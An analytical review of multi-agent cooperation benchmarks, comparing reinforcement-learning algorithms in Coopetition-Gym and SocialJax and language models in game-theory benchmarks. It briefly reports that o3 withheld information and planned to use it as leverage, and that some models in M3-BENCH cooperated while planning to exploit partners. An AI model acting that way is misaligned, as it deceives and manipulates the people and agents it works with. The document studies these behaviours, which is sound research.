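A direct test would train the same algorithms twice in one trust environment, once with the trust scores updating normally and once with them frozen. If the explanation is right, freezing the scores should remove most of the independent learner's advantage. Pant and Yu don't report such a test, but their class means allow a rougher one, comparing ISAC with its centralised version, MASAC. This comes closer to isolating the effect of the central critic than a comparison with COMA or QMIX, which learn in other ways. If the explanation holds, MASAC should fall furthest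 behind ISAC in trust and collective action.

| Class | ISAC's lead over MASAC | Best other independent learner against best centralised |
|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | +65% | −34% (FCP) |
| Trust | +20% | −30% (LOLA) |
| Collective action | +7% | −37% (FCP) |
| Reciprocity | +43% | −23% (FCP) |

ISAC beats MASAC in every class, and its lead is largest in interdependence, where relationships never change. This is the reverse of the predicted order. This comparison is also imperfect, because Pant and Yu trained ISAC with stable-baselines3, a widely used public library, and all the centralised algorithms with their own code. Some of ISAC's lead may come from better software.

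### A result about one algorithm

The last column of the table replaces ISAC with the next-best independent learner. Centralised training then leads in all four classes, by 23% to 37%, and the split between classes disappears. The original comparison therefore measures ISAC against the best of several centralised algorithms and provides little evidence about independent learning in general.

Other independent learners scored below random play in some classes. IPPO is the independent version of PPO, a popular algorithm that limits how much an agent's behaviour can change in one update. It scored 13,489 against random play's 17,595 in interdependence, 38,490 against 56,780 in collective action, and 31,450 against 42,680 in reciprocity. In trust, SelfPlay_PPO, which trains one PPO network against itself, scored 17,510 against random play's 32,418. A learner that does worse than chance has probably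 failed because of its settings or its code, so its score is weak evidence of whether independent learning suits the problem.

MAPPO, the centralised version of PPO, earned two to three times as much as IPPO in the three classes where IPPO fell below random play. A researcher who tested only these two algorithms would conclude that centralised training is better in all three classes. One who tested only ISAC and MASAC would conclude that independent learning is better in every class, and neither researcher would see the two-against-two split.

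ISAC's design may explain part of its success under fixed settings. It belongs to soft actor-critic, a family of algorithms that reward an agent for keeping some randomness in its choices, and it adjusts the strength of that reward automatically during training. IPPO has a similar setting, but it is fixed at 0.01. Pant and Yu tried values from 0.005 to 0.20 in a separate experiment, in which agents also chose how much of the shared value to take for themselves. Under the combination of rules they examined, most IPPO runs settled on taking nothing regardless of the setting, so the setting alone can't account for IPPO's behaviour in that experiment. They didn't run the same check on the twenty main environments.

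### Choosing the best after the fact

Picking the winner on each side after seeing the results introduces a bias. Every average is partly luck, and the algorithm that comes first is more likely to have had good luck than bad. Suppose all the algorithms are equally good and each measured average typically misses the true value by 2%. The highest of nine will then look about 3.0% better than it is, and the highest of seven about 2.7% better, so the side with more algorithms has a slight advantage.

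Selection bias in this study depends more on the number of close rivals than on the number of entrants. ISAC is so far ahead of the other independent learners that it would rank first among them with almost any seeds, so selection hardly inflates its score. COMA and QMIX are within 2% of each other in interdependence, so luck could decide which of them represents centralised training. With the same 2% error, picking the better of two equal algorithms adds about 1.1%, which is too little to explain the centralised lead in interdependence but would be a large part of the 2.9% lead in reciprocity. In trust and collective action, the bias raises the centralised score, so ISAC's leads may be slightly understated.

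Choosing a representative for each class also makes centralised training look more versatile than any one centralised algorithm is. QMIX represents it in interdependence, COMA in trust and reciprocity, and MASAC in collective action. If COMA represents it in all four classes, ISAC and COMA still each have the higher mean in two. ISAC is ahead by 12% in trust and 58% in collective action, and behind by 6% and 3% in the other two. If QMIX represents it in all four, ISAC also leads in reciprocity, by 3%. Researchers can avoid this bias by using some seeds to choose the representatives and the others to measure the gap.

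### Changing the reward changes the leader

All the gaps above come from the integrated reward. In AppleAppStore, a reciprocity environment with Apple and two developers, Pant and Yu also give the gap under the other two rewards:

| Reward configuration | Gap | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Private: own payoff only | +8.1% | Independent |
| Integrated: own payoff plus weighted partner payoffs | −1.7% | Centralised |
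| Cooperative: group average | −3.5% | Centralised |

The rules of the environment are the same in all three cases, so the class label alone can't determine which method performs best. Pant and Yu conclude that centralised training gains an advantage when the reward includes partners' payoffs. A central critic receives the partners' observations, which plausibly helps an agent predict a reward that depends on those partners.

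Pant and Yu also argue that the size of the reward can't be the cause, because it would produce a steady shift across the three configurations. But the gap does shift steadily, from +8.1 to −1.7 to −3.5. The reward formulas support a better argument. The cooperative reward is an average, so it is about as large as the private one, while the integrated reward is larger because it adds payoffs together. If size were the cause, the cooperative result should resemble the private one, and it doesn't. They give no intervals for these three gaps, although they report that the pattern held when they added seeds.

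The leading algorithm changes between the private and integrated rewards in 11 of the 20 environments, where about ten would change if a coin toss decided each leader. But in nine of those 11, independent learning leads under the private reward and centralised training leads under the integrated one. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so this is moderate evidence that the reward affects which algorithm leads.

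The choice of reward can also determine whether an algorithm works. In CooperativeNegotiation, MASAC earned about 24,000 under the integrated reward but ended with a negative return in three of seven runs under the private reward. In ApacheProject, by contrast, MADDPG, MATD3 and M3DDPG failed in every run under the integrated and cooperative rewards but succeeded in 35 of 39 runs under the private reward.

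Pant and Yu followed up these failures with 135 shorter runs, in which they also made the critic learn up to 100 times more slowly. All 135 broke down at step 120, including those with the private reward. Pant and Yu think some of the longer runs survived because their agents collected more experience before their first update. If so, the failures depend on an ordinary training setting as well as on the reward, and changing that setting might change the ranking.

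Pant and Yu also measured how much of each return comes from partners' payoffs, by comparing returns under the integrated and private rewards. The median share is 60% in collective action, 31% in interdependence, 29% in reciprocity and 24% in trust. Much of this difference could come from group size, since collective action has the largest groups and most trust environments are pairs. If an agent counts each partner's payoff at half weight and everyone earns the same, partners supply a third of its return in a pair and 60% in a group of four, even if no agent changes its behaviour.

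### Tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat ranks fifth of eighteen in reciprocity, where it is compared with sixteen trained algorithms and random play. Its average of 110,098 is higher than that of twelve trained algorithms and about 13% below COMA's. It ranks sixth in collective action, seventh in trust and twelfth in interdependence.

If every agent in a run plays tit-for-tat, the agents copy one another and their cooperation stays near its starting level. The score would then depend mostly on the opening moves, so it would not show that reciprocity environments reward reciprocating. To test that, researchers would have to pair tit-for-tat with partners that sometimes defect. The score is still a useful minimum for learning algorithms, most of which scored below this simple rule after a million training steps.

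### Results from other suites

Melting Pot is an older and larger collection of social environments that tests trained agents with unfamiliar partners. It would be a natural place to look for the same split, but its results are hard to recheck. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *SocialJax* that the code for Melting Pot's baseline algorithms isn't public and that training in it can require more than 1,000 processors. They rebuilt nine social dilemmas, mostly from Melting Pot, to run much faster on graphics chips.

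They also compared MAPPO with IPPO, which is a fairer test of the central critic than comparing ISAC with COMA. MAPPO did well in Clean Up, where agents must clean a river before apples will grow, and in Mushrooms, where some mushrooms feed only the other players. It did worse than IPPO with a shared group reward in Gift Refinement, where tokens triple when an agent gives them away, and in Harvest: Partnership, where two agents must guard an orchard together. Guo and colleagues class both Clean Up and Harvest: Partnership as tragedies of the commons, so the better method varies within a class. IPPO's respectable results also suggest that its failure in Coopetition-Gym isn't inherent to the algorithm.

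Another of their experiments varied how much reward the agents share. At a ratio of 0.25, an agent values its partner's reward a quarter as much as its own, and at a ratio of 1, it values all rewards equally. The table shows the lowest ratio tested that brought the group within 5% of its best return. It also shows the main motive to defect, greed or fear, which Guo and colleagues identified by mixing cooperative and selfish agents and comparing their returns.

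| Environment | Named dilemma | Motive | Sharing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coop Mining | Stag Hunt | Greed | 0.25 |
| Clean Up | Tragedy of the commons | Greed | 0.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Prisoner's Dilemma | Greed | 0.5 |
| Coins | Prisoner's Dilemma | Fear | 0.5 |
| Mushrooms | Chicken | Fear | 0.5 |
| Harvest: Closed | Tragedy of the commons | Fear | 0.75 |
| Harvest: Partnership | Tragedy of the commons | Fear | 0.75 |
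| Harvest: Open | Tragedy of the commons | Fear | 1 |
| Gift Refinement | Stag Hunt | Fear | 1 |

The named dilemmas are a poor guide to how much sharing a group needs, as the two Stag Hunts are at opposite ends of the table. The measured motives are a better guide, since every environment with greed needs a ratio of 0.5 or lower and every environment with fear needs 0.5 or higher. In Clean Up, complete sharing reduced the group's return from 1,780 to 970, perhaps because agents could no longer tell which of their actions had earned the reward, or because they left the cleaning to others.

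The effect of a central critic also tended to differ between greed and fear environments. Guo and colleagues counted cooperative behaviour in each environment, such as river tiles cleaned or tokens received. By these counts, MAPPO was more cooperative than IPPO with the shared reward in all three greed environments and less cooperative in four of the six fear environments.

Nine environments is a small sample, and nobody predicted these patterns in advance. The researchers also identified the motives from agents trained with the same methods, so the two sets of results aren't fully independent. Even so, this is better evidence for class differences than the split in Coopetition-Gym, because the amount of sharing varied while the algorithm stayed the same. It supports classes based on measured incentives more than classes based on a dilemma's name, and the two can conflict. By the definitions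 of Leibo and colleagues, a Stag Hunt involves fear and Chicken involves greed, but Coop Mining and Mushrooms have the opposite motives.

### Replication

No other team appears to have repeated the Coopetition-Gym comparison. Pant and Yu released the paper in May 2026, and that month their project website still described the full results as "forthcoming" (*Benchmark Results*, 2026). They ran one seed on two separate sets of machines and got identical results in all 267 cases they could compare. This is a good sign that others can reproduce the numbers, but a rerun with the same code and settings would also reproduce any mistakes in them.

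The code and data are public, and the study cost about $10,500 in computing. Testing whether the split holds would cost much less because it would need only four algorithms. A team could train ISAC, MASAC, IPPO and MAPPO in the same software, tune each with equal effort, and check whether a central critic helps SAC and PPO in the same classes.

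## Do language-model agents also differ from class to class?

Language models' rankings also change from one kind of social problem to another. In one benchmark, two models tie overall, but one cooperates three times as often in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the other almost three times as often in the Stag Hunt. Some ranking changes, however, come from the wording of a problem, the choice of score, or a setting such as how many past rounds a model is given. The studies group problems by game, cooperation mechanism or required skill, so their groups only roughly match the four classes of Coopetition-Gym.

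Elif Akata and colleagues made an early comparison in *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 did well in repeated games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where self-interest was rewarded, though it never cooperated again with a partner that had defected once. It did worse in the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option, even though taking turns would have been better for both players.

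The models in the studies below are more recent, but most already have successors. How their ranking changes between problems is therefore more useful to know than which model ranks first.

### Fifteen models in six games

The largest changes in ranking appear in *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,535 short stories about high-stakes decisions. The stories are two-player games that GPT-5.1 generated from a public list of AI risks. In one story, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Two people who read 30 of the stories without seeing any payoffs agreed on the type of game in 26.

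Each of the 15 models played both sides of every story once. A model's score is how often its choices gave the two sides the highest combined payoff. The table shows percentage scores for seven of the models. In the Coordination games, players only need to make the same choice. The overall score also includes 28 stories without conflict, which almost every model got right.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Battle of the Sexes | Stag Hunt | Coordination | Overall |
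|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 92 | 68 | 70 | 91 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 87 | 44 | 84 | 78 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 88 | 45 | 72 | 66 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 91 | 40 | 31 | 81 | 63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 91 | 57 | 85 | 89 | 63 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27 | 36 | 40 | 85 | 67 | 48 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 54 | 50 | 20 | 88 | 35 |
| Average of all 15 | 47 | 77 | 47 | 57 | 80 | 61 |

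Claude Opus 4.5 is first in the Prisoner's Dilemma and seventh in the Stag Hunt. Gemini 3 Flash rises from eleventh to joint first between the same two games. GPT-4o is third in the Prisoner's Dilemma but fourteenth in Coordination. Grok is fifth in Coordination and last in the other two games. When Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of the models five more times on a sample of the stories, most scores moved by only a few points, so chance can't explain such large changes in rank.

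GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash tie overall. Gemini's scores are consistent with defecting only when that is the better choice whatever the other player does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-5.2 cooperates more often in that game but usually takes the safe option in the Stag Hunt. The tie depends on almost a third of the stories being Prisoner's Dilemmas. If all six games counted equally, Gemini would lead 73% to 67%.

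Newer models still struggle with the Battle of the Sexes. They average 47%, no better than tossing coins, which would produce matching choices half the time. But these stories allow only one choice, so the models couldn't take turns as they could in Akata and colleagues' games. Coordination scores are higher partly because models often pick whichever option comes first. Shuffling the options lowered the average by 10.5 points.

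### The effect of wording

The wording of a story can matter as much as the type of game. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoffs to the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken stories, the share of choices that were best for both sides together fell by an average of 10.6 points. When they presented only the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, without a story, models defected about 91% of the time. The large differences between models in the table therefore depend on the stories, even though removing the stories doesn't change the incentives.

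Tewolde and colleagues used bare payoffs and told each model to maximise its own points. They gave the actions labels such as "A0" to make models less likely to recognise a famous game. Without any cooperation mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had cooperated in 75% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, so a score for "the Prisoner's Dilemma" is hard to interpret without the prompt that produced it.

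### Cooperation and payoff

GPT-4o ranks third of 15 in one benchmark's Prisoner's Dilemma and last of six in the other's, mainly because the two benchmarks score the same kind of behaviour differently.

In Tewolde and colleagues' version, GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time without a mechanism. Suppose it cooperates exactly half the time and the other five models always defect. GPT-4o then averages 0.5 against each of them and 1.5 against a copy of itself, or 0.67 overall. A model that always defects averages 2 against GPT-4o and 1 against every other opponent, or 1.17 overall. The measured averages were 0.722 for GPT-4o and 1.167 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning.

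GPT-4o therefore came last because it cooperated more and other models gained by exploiting it. Cobben and colleagues score models by the players' combined payoff, so cooperating raises a model's score. They also pair each model with itself, which protects cooperative models from exploitation. When they paired different models, scores fell by 6 points on average, and the most cooperative models lost the most.

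### Which mechanisms work in which games

Adding a cooperation mechanism changes the results much more than changing the game does. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The table shows how far each mechanism moved the average payoff from the level where everyone defects (0%) toward the level where everyone cooperates (100%). The percentages for individual games are calculated from the published payoffs.

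| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
| Reputation, earlier partners' records too | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 69 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

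Contracts worked best in every game except the Trust Game, where repetition did. Their lead over repetition was much larger in the public-goods game, at 88% against 33%. One likely reason for the exception is that most models wrote poor contracts for the Trust Game. Their proposals would have made cooperation stable only 50% to 67% of the time, compared with 83% for Claude's. In the public-goods game, 94% of all proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the other players did.

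Reputation was the weakest mechanism in all four dilemmas, and the extra records weakened it further. Models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record, which suggests that reputation was weak because a good record brought little benefit. A bad record did reduce cooperation, and models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected.

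But the order of the mechanisms almost reverses in the Stag Hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues included as a check. The average payoff there was 4.96 with the simpler form of reputation, 4.79 with repetition, 4.71 with mediation and 4.33 with contracts, compared with 3.67 without a mechanism. Players in a Stag Hunt want to cooperate if they expect others to, and a record of past play may be enough to show that they will. Contracts add rules that weaker models can misunderstand. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B both averaged only about 3.5 with contracts.

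The differences between mechanisms also depend on which models take part. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. After 1,000 steps, average payoffs reached at least 99% of the cooperative level with each of repetition, mediation and contracts. Without a mechanism, they fell from 7% to 2%. Most of repetition's disadvantage in the table therefore comes from models that would become rare if users switched to more successful ones. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run this simulation for reputation, because players keep changing partners under that mechanism.

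### GPT-4o under reputation

Of the six models, GPT-4o has the lowest average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma when there is no mechanism (0.722) and the highest with the simpler form of reputation (1.578). This reversal doesn't occur in every game. The table shows GPT-4o's rank by average payoff.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
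| None | 6 | 6 | 6 | joint 4 |
| Repetition | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Reputation, earlier partners' records too | 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Mediation | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Contracts | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

GPT-4o ranks last in 15 of the 24 combinations and in the top two in only four, all of them with reputation. Its rank does not improve this way in the Trust Game or the Traveler's Dilemma. The result depends on the game as well as the mechanism, so describing GPT-4o as "good at reputation" would be misleading.

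Even GPT-4o's first place in the Prisoner's Dilemma is uncertain. Claude was second with 1.535, and the gap of 0.043 is smaller than the uncertainty in GPT-4o's average (±0.128). When Tewolde and colleagues varied the number of visible rounds and the chance of another round, GPT-4o led in only two of five settings with the simpler form of reputation and one of five with the fuller form.

Averaged over the four dilemmas, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning comes first with repetition and contracts but last with both forms of reputation, where Qwen3-30B comes first. Yet in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the fuller reputation records, Gemini rose from last place (1.093) to first (1.890) when models saw two past rounds instead of three. A change of rank between mechanisms means little if showing models one fewer round can change ranks as much within a single mechanism.

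### Interventions in the high-stakes stories

Cobben and colleagues tested five interventions on six models by adding a passage to each story. The passages described messages between the players, binding contracts, penalties, payments, or a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side. All five raised the average score, which started at 62%. The gains ranged from 3 points for contracts to 31 points for the mediator.

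Contracts are the weakest intervention in Cobben and colleagues' study and the strongest in Tewolde and colleagues' dilemmas, but the two teams use the word differently. Cobben and colleagues' contracts commit players to particular actions instead of setting payments. Their mediator also differs, because it advises players rather than acting for them.

In theory, a mediator's advice shouldn't help in a Prisoner's Dilemma, since defecting still yields a higher payoff whatever the mediator recommends. Tewolde and colleagues left such advice out of their benchmark for this reason. Yet the mediator's gain is too large to have come only from the other games. With the mediator, an average of 93% of results were best for both sides together, and the Prisoner's Dilemma makes up almost a third of the stories. If all stories counted equally, at least 78% of the Prisoner's Dilemma results must have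 been best for both sides together. The models seem to have followed the recommendation despite an incentive to ignore it, which a classification based only on payoffs wouldn't predict.

An intervention can also improve the average result while making outcomes worse in one class. In Chicken, both sides went straight and crashed in 6% of cases without an intervention, but in 38% with contracts and 26% with messages. Models often went straight after reading that the other side would swerve.

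The effect also varied by model. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 31 points on average and GPT-5 Mini only 4. DeepSeek had more room to improve because it started at 46%, while GPT-5 Mini started at 67%.

### Different agents built on one model

In the studies above, the agents differ mainly in their underlying language model. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports a 2024 contest in which all agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B. The agents differed in their design because the 25 teams each coded their own components around the model, such as memory, calculations and instructions for planning.

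The contest had five settings. Merchants haggled over prices, workers decided whether to strike, friends agreed on a pub, villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Copies of the submitted agent made up most of the group in some runs, while in others the agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the others. The organisers kept the final scenarios hidden until the teams had submitted their agents.

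The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scenario averages varied widely, and one was close to 0.9. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the skills it required. They estimated that having to persuade, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour lowered an average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

These estimates separate the skills less well than they appear to. Of the five settings, only haggling lacks the persuasion label, so anything else that makes haggling easier for a language model could look like an effect of persuasion. Only the pub setting has the coordination label, and only the reality show has the label for following conventions, so each of those estimates is closely tied to one setting.

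The contest gives stronger evidence that average performance changes from class to class than that the ranking of agents does. The organisers did find, though, that persuasion was the main skill separating the best agents from a simple baseline, and that the worst agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several teams said their agents had done much better in the public practice scenarios, so part of the variation may reflect how closely a hidden scenario resembled the practice ones.

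### When helping costs nothing

A model can fail to cooperate because its interests conflict with others', because it is unwilling to help, or because it can't do its part of the task. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed the conflict of interest to study the other two causes.

In their environment, ten agents, all copies of one model, each hold some of 100 pieces of information. Each agent has two tasks at a time and needs particular pieces from the others to complete them. Agents can request and send information without penalty, and a sender keeps what it sends. The researchers tell every agent to maximise the group's total revenue and to cooperate. A simple program completes 204 tasks in 20 rounds by requesting the pieces it needs, answering every request and submitting finished tasks.

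The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. If requests are automatic, poor results should come from agents not sharing. If sharing is automatic, poor results should come from agents not asking for the right pieces or not submitting their work. The table gives the number of tasks completed as a percentage of the 204 that the simple program completed.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
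|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both do badly on their own. Gemini 2.5 Flash shares information readily but struggles with the rest of the task, while o3 can do the task but withholds information. o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage in 39% of its private notes, although the rules didn't include trading and it gained nothing by waiting. The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such plans.

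The remedies mostly fit this diagnosis. When agents received a small bonus for each piece they shared, o3 completed almost three times as many tasks, about half of the simple program's total. GPT-5 mini's output rose by 75% with the bonus and by 99% with step-by-step instructions. But GPT-5 mini did very well once sharing was automated, which suggests that its main problem was unwillingness to share, so the bonus should have helped it more than the instructions did.

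The results for o3-mini also cast doubt on the separation. It completed 50% of the possible tasks when it made its own requests but only 17% when the system made them automatically. Yadav and colleagues attribute the lower score to withholding, but o3-mini answered 95% of the requests it received in the first condition. It may instead have failed to handle the large number of automatic requests.

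Cobben and colleagues' benchmark also included GPT-5 mini, which scored 100% on the stories without conflict. In each of those stories, the model makes one choice, and the correct choice is also the best one for the model itself. Yadav and colleagues' agents have to keep track of requests for 20 rounds and gain nothing for themselves by answering them. A "no conflict" class could contain both kinds of problem, so it would need more than one score.

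### What changes with group size

Most of these studies involve pairs or small groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used groups of up to 256 agents by having models write their strategies in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described a strategy in words and then turned it into a short program. Half the prompts were for strategies that served the group, and half were for strategies that served the individual. The researchers could then run the programs thousands of times without calling the models again.

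The programs played a public-goods game and two other collective-action games. In the collective-risk game, everyone is safe if at least half the group contributes. In the common-pool game, players take from a stock that recovers only if enough of them show restraint.

The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and prompt type of more successful users. The table shows the most common model at the end, its share of users (both prompt types combined), and how close the population came to the best possible total payoff.

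| Game | Groups of 4: leading model | Groups of 4: payoff | Groups of 64: leading model | Groups of 64: payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Gemini, 44% | 65% | GPT, 73% | 4% |
| Collective risk | GPT, 47% | 57% | GPT, 87% | 23% |
| Common pool | Gemini, 84% | 91% | Claude, 47% | 15% |

Larger groups did much worse in all three games, and in two of them the leading model changed. With groups of 64, selfish strategies made up at least 81% of the population in every game. The leading model also differs between games in the same broad class, so a single collective-action score for each model would hide much of the variation.

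Group size can change how models rank even if their behaviour stays the same, as Gemini's strategies show. In the common-pool game, they did best of the three in small groups, whatever the mix of group-minded and selfish strategies. In groups of 64, they reached only 50% of the possible payoff, even when every strategy came from a prompt that put the group first. In the public-goods game, Gemini's group-minded strategies typically cooperated only if all three partners had cooperated in the previous round. If its common-pool strategies were similarly strict, a few defectors in a large group would stop everyone else from cooperating.

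But the contributor's return also changes with group size. In the public-goods game, a contribution of 1 always creates 2 units for the group to share. The contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so the net loss from contributing almost doubles. To test size alone, the researchers could have raised the benefit in proportion to group size, so that each contribution created 32 units in a group of 64.

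More cooperation isn't always better. In the collective-risk game, once half the group has contributed, further contributions are wasted, and groups made up entirely of cooperative strategies scored lower than mixed ones. Ranking the strategies by cooperation rate would give a different order from ranking them by total payoff.

### What outcome scores miss

Scores based on actions don't show why a model cooperated. *M3-BENCH* gives separate scores for what models do, how they explain their decisions, and what they say to other players. It covers 24 games at four levels: single decisions between two players, repeated games, group problems, and games with hidden information. Eleven models and 50 people took part.

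Across levels, the models' average action score changed much more than their order. GPT-5.1 was first or joint first at every level, and Mistral Large 3 was always last. The order differed in some individual games. In one repeated game, for instance, gpt-oss-120b scored 90 and GPT-5.1 scored 82. Scores generally fell on the hardest level, with GPT-5.1 dropping from 93.0 on single decisions to 86.2 in games with hidden information. The levels are broad groups of increasing complexity, so they may partly measure general ability, which would help keep the same models at the top.

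The models' ranking changed far more between actions, reasoning and communication. In games with hidden information, DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale had the highest score of the 11 models for reasoning (94.0) and the lowest for communication (58.0), and it came seventh for actions (78.2). GPT-5 Pro had a similar gap, scoring 92.0 for reasoning and 66.8 for communication. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the reasoning, including its own, so small differences in those scores should be read with some caution.

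The separate scores also showed that some models cooperated while planning to take advantage of their partners. Tewolde and colleagues found a less worrying version of this, in which models with a cooperation mechanism in place most often justified their choices by their own payoff. Their cooperation might therefore disappear if the mechanism were removed. In Cobben and colleagues' stories, by contrast, the reasoning behind good joint outcomes more often showed concern for everyone's welfare, while the reasoning behind bad ones was more often about maximising payoffs.

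Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasons may not have caused its choice. A stronger test would keep the story and the available actions the same, change only the incentive to cooperate, and see whether the model still cooperates.

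## Do the four classes measure different things?

The published results don't show that the four classes of Coopetition-Gym measure different abilities, although their stated rules differ. Several environments fit more than one class, group size differs between classes, and algorithms that do well in one class mostly do well in the others.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. If children take a spelling test on a keyboard and slow typists run out of time, the score partly measures typing. Similarly, an agent might do badly in the trust class because it neglects its trust score, because it learns slowly, or because its runs end early.

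Researchers can check whether the environments in a class belong together, whether the classes also differ in some way unrelated to their mechanisms, whether the mechanism each class is named after affects the results, and whether scores agree more within classes than between them.

### Which environments belong together

Pant and Yu are inconsistent about which of the Samsung–Sony and Renault–Nissan case studies belongs to trust and which to interdependence. Each class normally has its own kind of reference policy, but in their results one interdependence environment has the trust reference and one trust environment has the interdependence reference. These may be the two case studies. If so, swapping them would change the average reference return by only about 2% in interdependence and 1% in trust, though the learning algorithms' averages could change more. Neither label is simply wrong,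 since Pant and Yu write that reproducing the history of the Samsung–Sony venture requires both mechanisms.

The other five interdependence environments also seem to involve trust or reputation, so the boundary between interdependence and trust is unclear for them too. Relationships in the interdependence class are supposed to stay fixed during a run, but Coopetition-Gym's *Parameter Reference* gives PlatformEcosystem the same rates of trust gain and loss as TrustDilemma, and it starts Renault–Nissan with a trust score of 0.30. The *Environment Reference* rates PartnerHoldUp's sensitivity to trust as "Very High", above TrustDilemma's "High", and lists a collapse of trust as one way a SynergySearch run can end. DynamicPartnerSelection matches partners by reputation.

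This is probably because all twenty environments build on shared code that calculates both interdependence payoffs and trust. But the documentation may not match the version Pant and Yu used for training. It lists the dependencies between Samsung and Sony as 0.45 and 0.40, while the paper lists them as 0.64 and 0.86.

Reputation matters in environments from three of the classes. It affects who finds partners in DynamicPartnerSelection (interdependence), multiplies rewards by between 0.40 and 1.30 in ReputationMarket (trust), and influences how others treat an agent in Coopetition-Gym's *IndirectReciprocity-v0* (reciprocity). An agent has to learn nearly the same thing in all three environments, that cheating one partner worsens its outcomes with the others.

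AppleAppStore is the hardest to classify. Pant and Yu describe it as the only one of their four case studies in which all four mechanisms are active at once. Its score counts towards reciprocity, but an agent could score badly because of any of the four mechanisms.

### Group size and early endings

Collective-action environments have larger groups than most trust environments, so results could differ between the two classes even if free-riding and trust were equally hard for the agents.

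Pant and Yu's figures for partner payoffs show how. Suppose n agents each earn a payoff of p, and the integrated reward counts every partner's payoff at a weight of D. An agent's own payoff contributes p, and its n − 1 partners together contribute (n − 1)Dp. The share of the reward that comes from partners is therefore:

(n − 1)D / (1 + (n − 1)D)

If D is 0.5, the share rises from 33% in a pair to 67% with five agents and 71% with six. The table compares the median this formula predicts for each class with the median Pant and Yu report.

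| Class | Agents in each environment | Predicted median at D = 0.5 | Reported median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | 2, 2, 2, 4, 5 | 33% | 30.9% |
| Trust | 2, 2, 2, 2, 5 | 33% | 24.2% |
| Collective action | 4, 4, 4, 5, 6 | 60% | 59.7% |
| Reciprocity | 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 50% | 29.2% |

The reported gap between trust and collective action is 35.5 percentage points, and group size alone predicts about 27 of those points. The prediction is much too high for reciprocity, probably because partners in that class depend on each other less. The documentation implies a D of 0.12 for the six agents in GraduatedSanction, which lowers the predicted share from 71% to 38%.

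Pant and Yu note that within collective action, the share grows with group size roughly as 1 − 1/n. The formula above gives the same result when D is 1, so the pattern describes simple addition and is not specific to free-riding. The 1 − 1/n pattern also predicts at least 75% for these groups, but the middle half of the reported values lies between 50% and 70%.

The reported shares compare returns under the integrated and private rewards. They don't isolate partner payoffs either, because the integrated reward also includes each class's own extra term. In a fully loyal team, the loyalty term can be almost as large as the payoff.

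Four algorithms (MAPPO, IA2C, IPPO and SelfPlay_PPO) have median shares below 20%. Pant and Yu conclude that these algorithms behave much the same whether or not the reward includes partners' payoffs. But at D = 0.5, a pair of agents that didn't change their behaviour would still have a share of 33%. A lower share suggests the agents earned smaller payoffs after training on the integrated reward.

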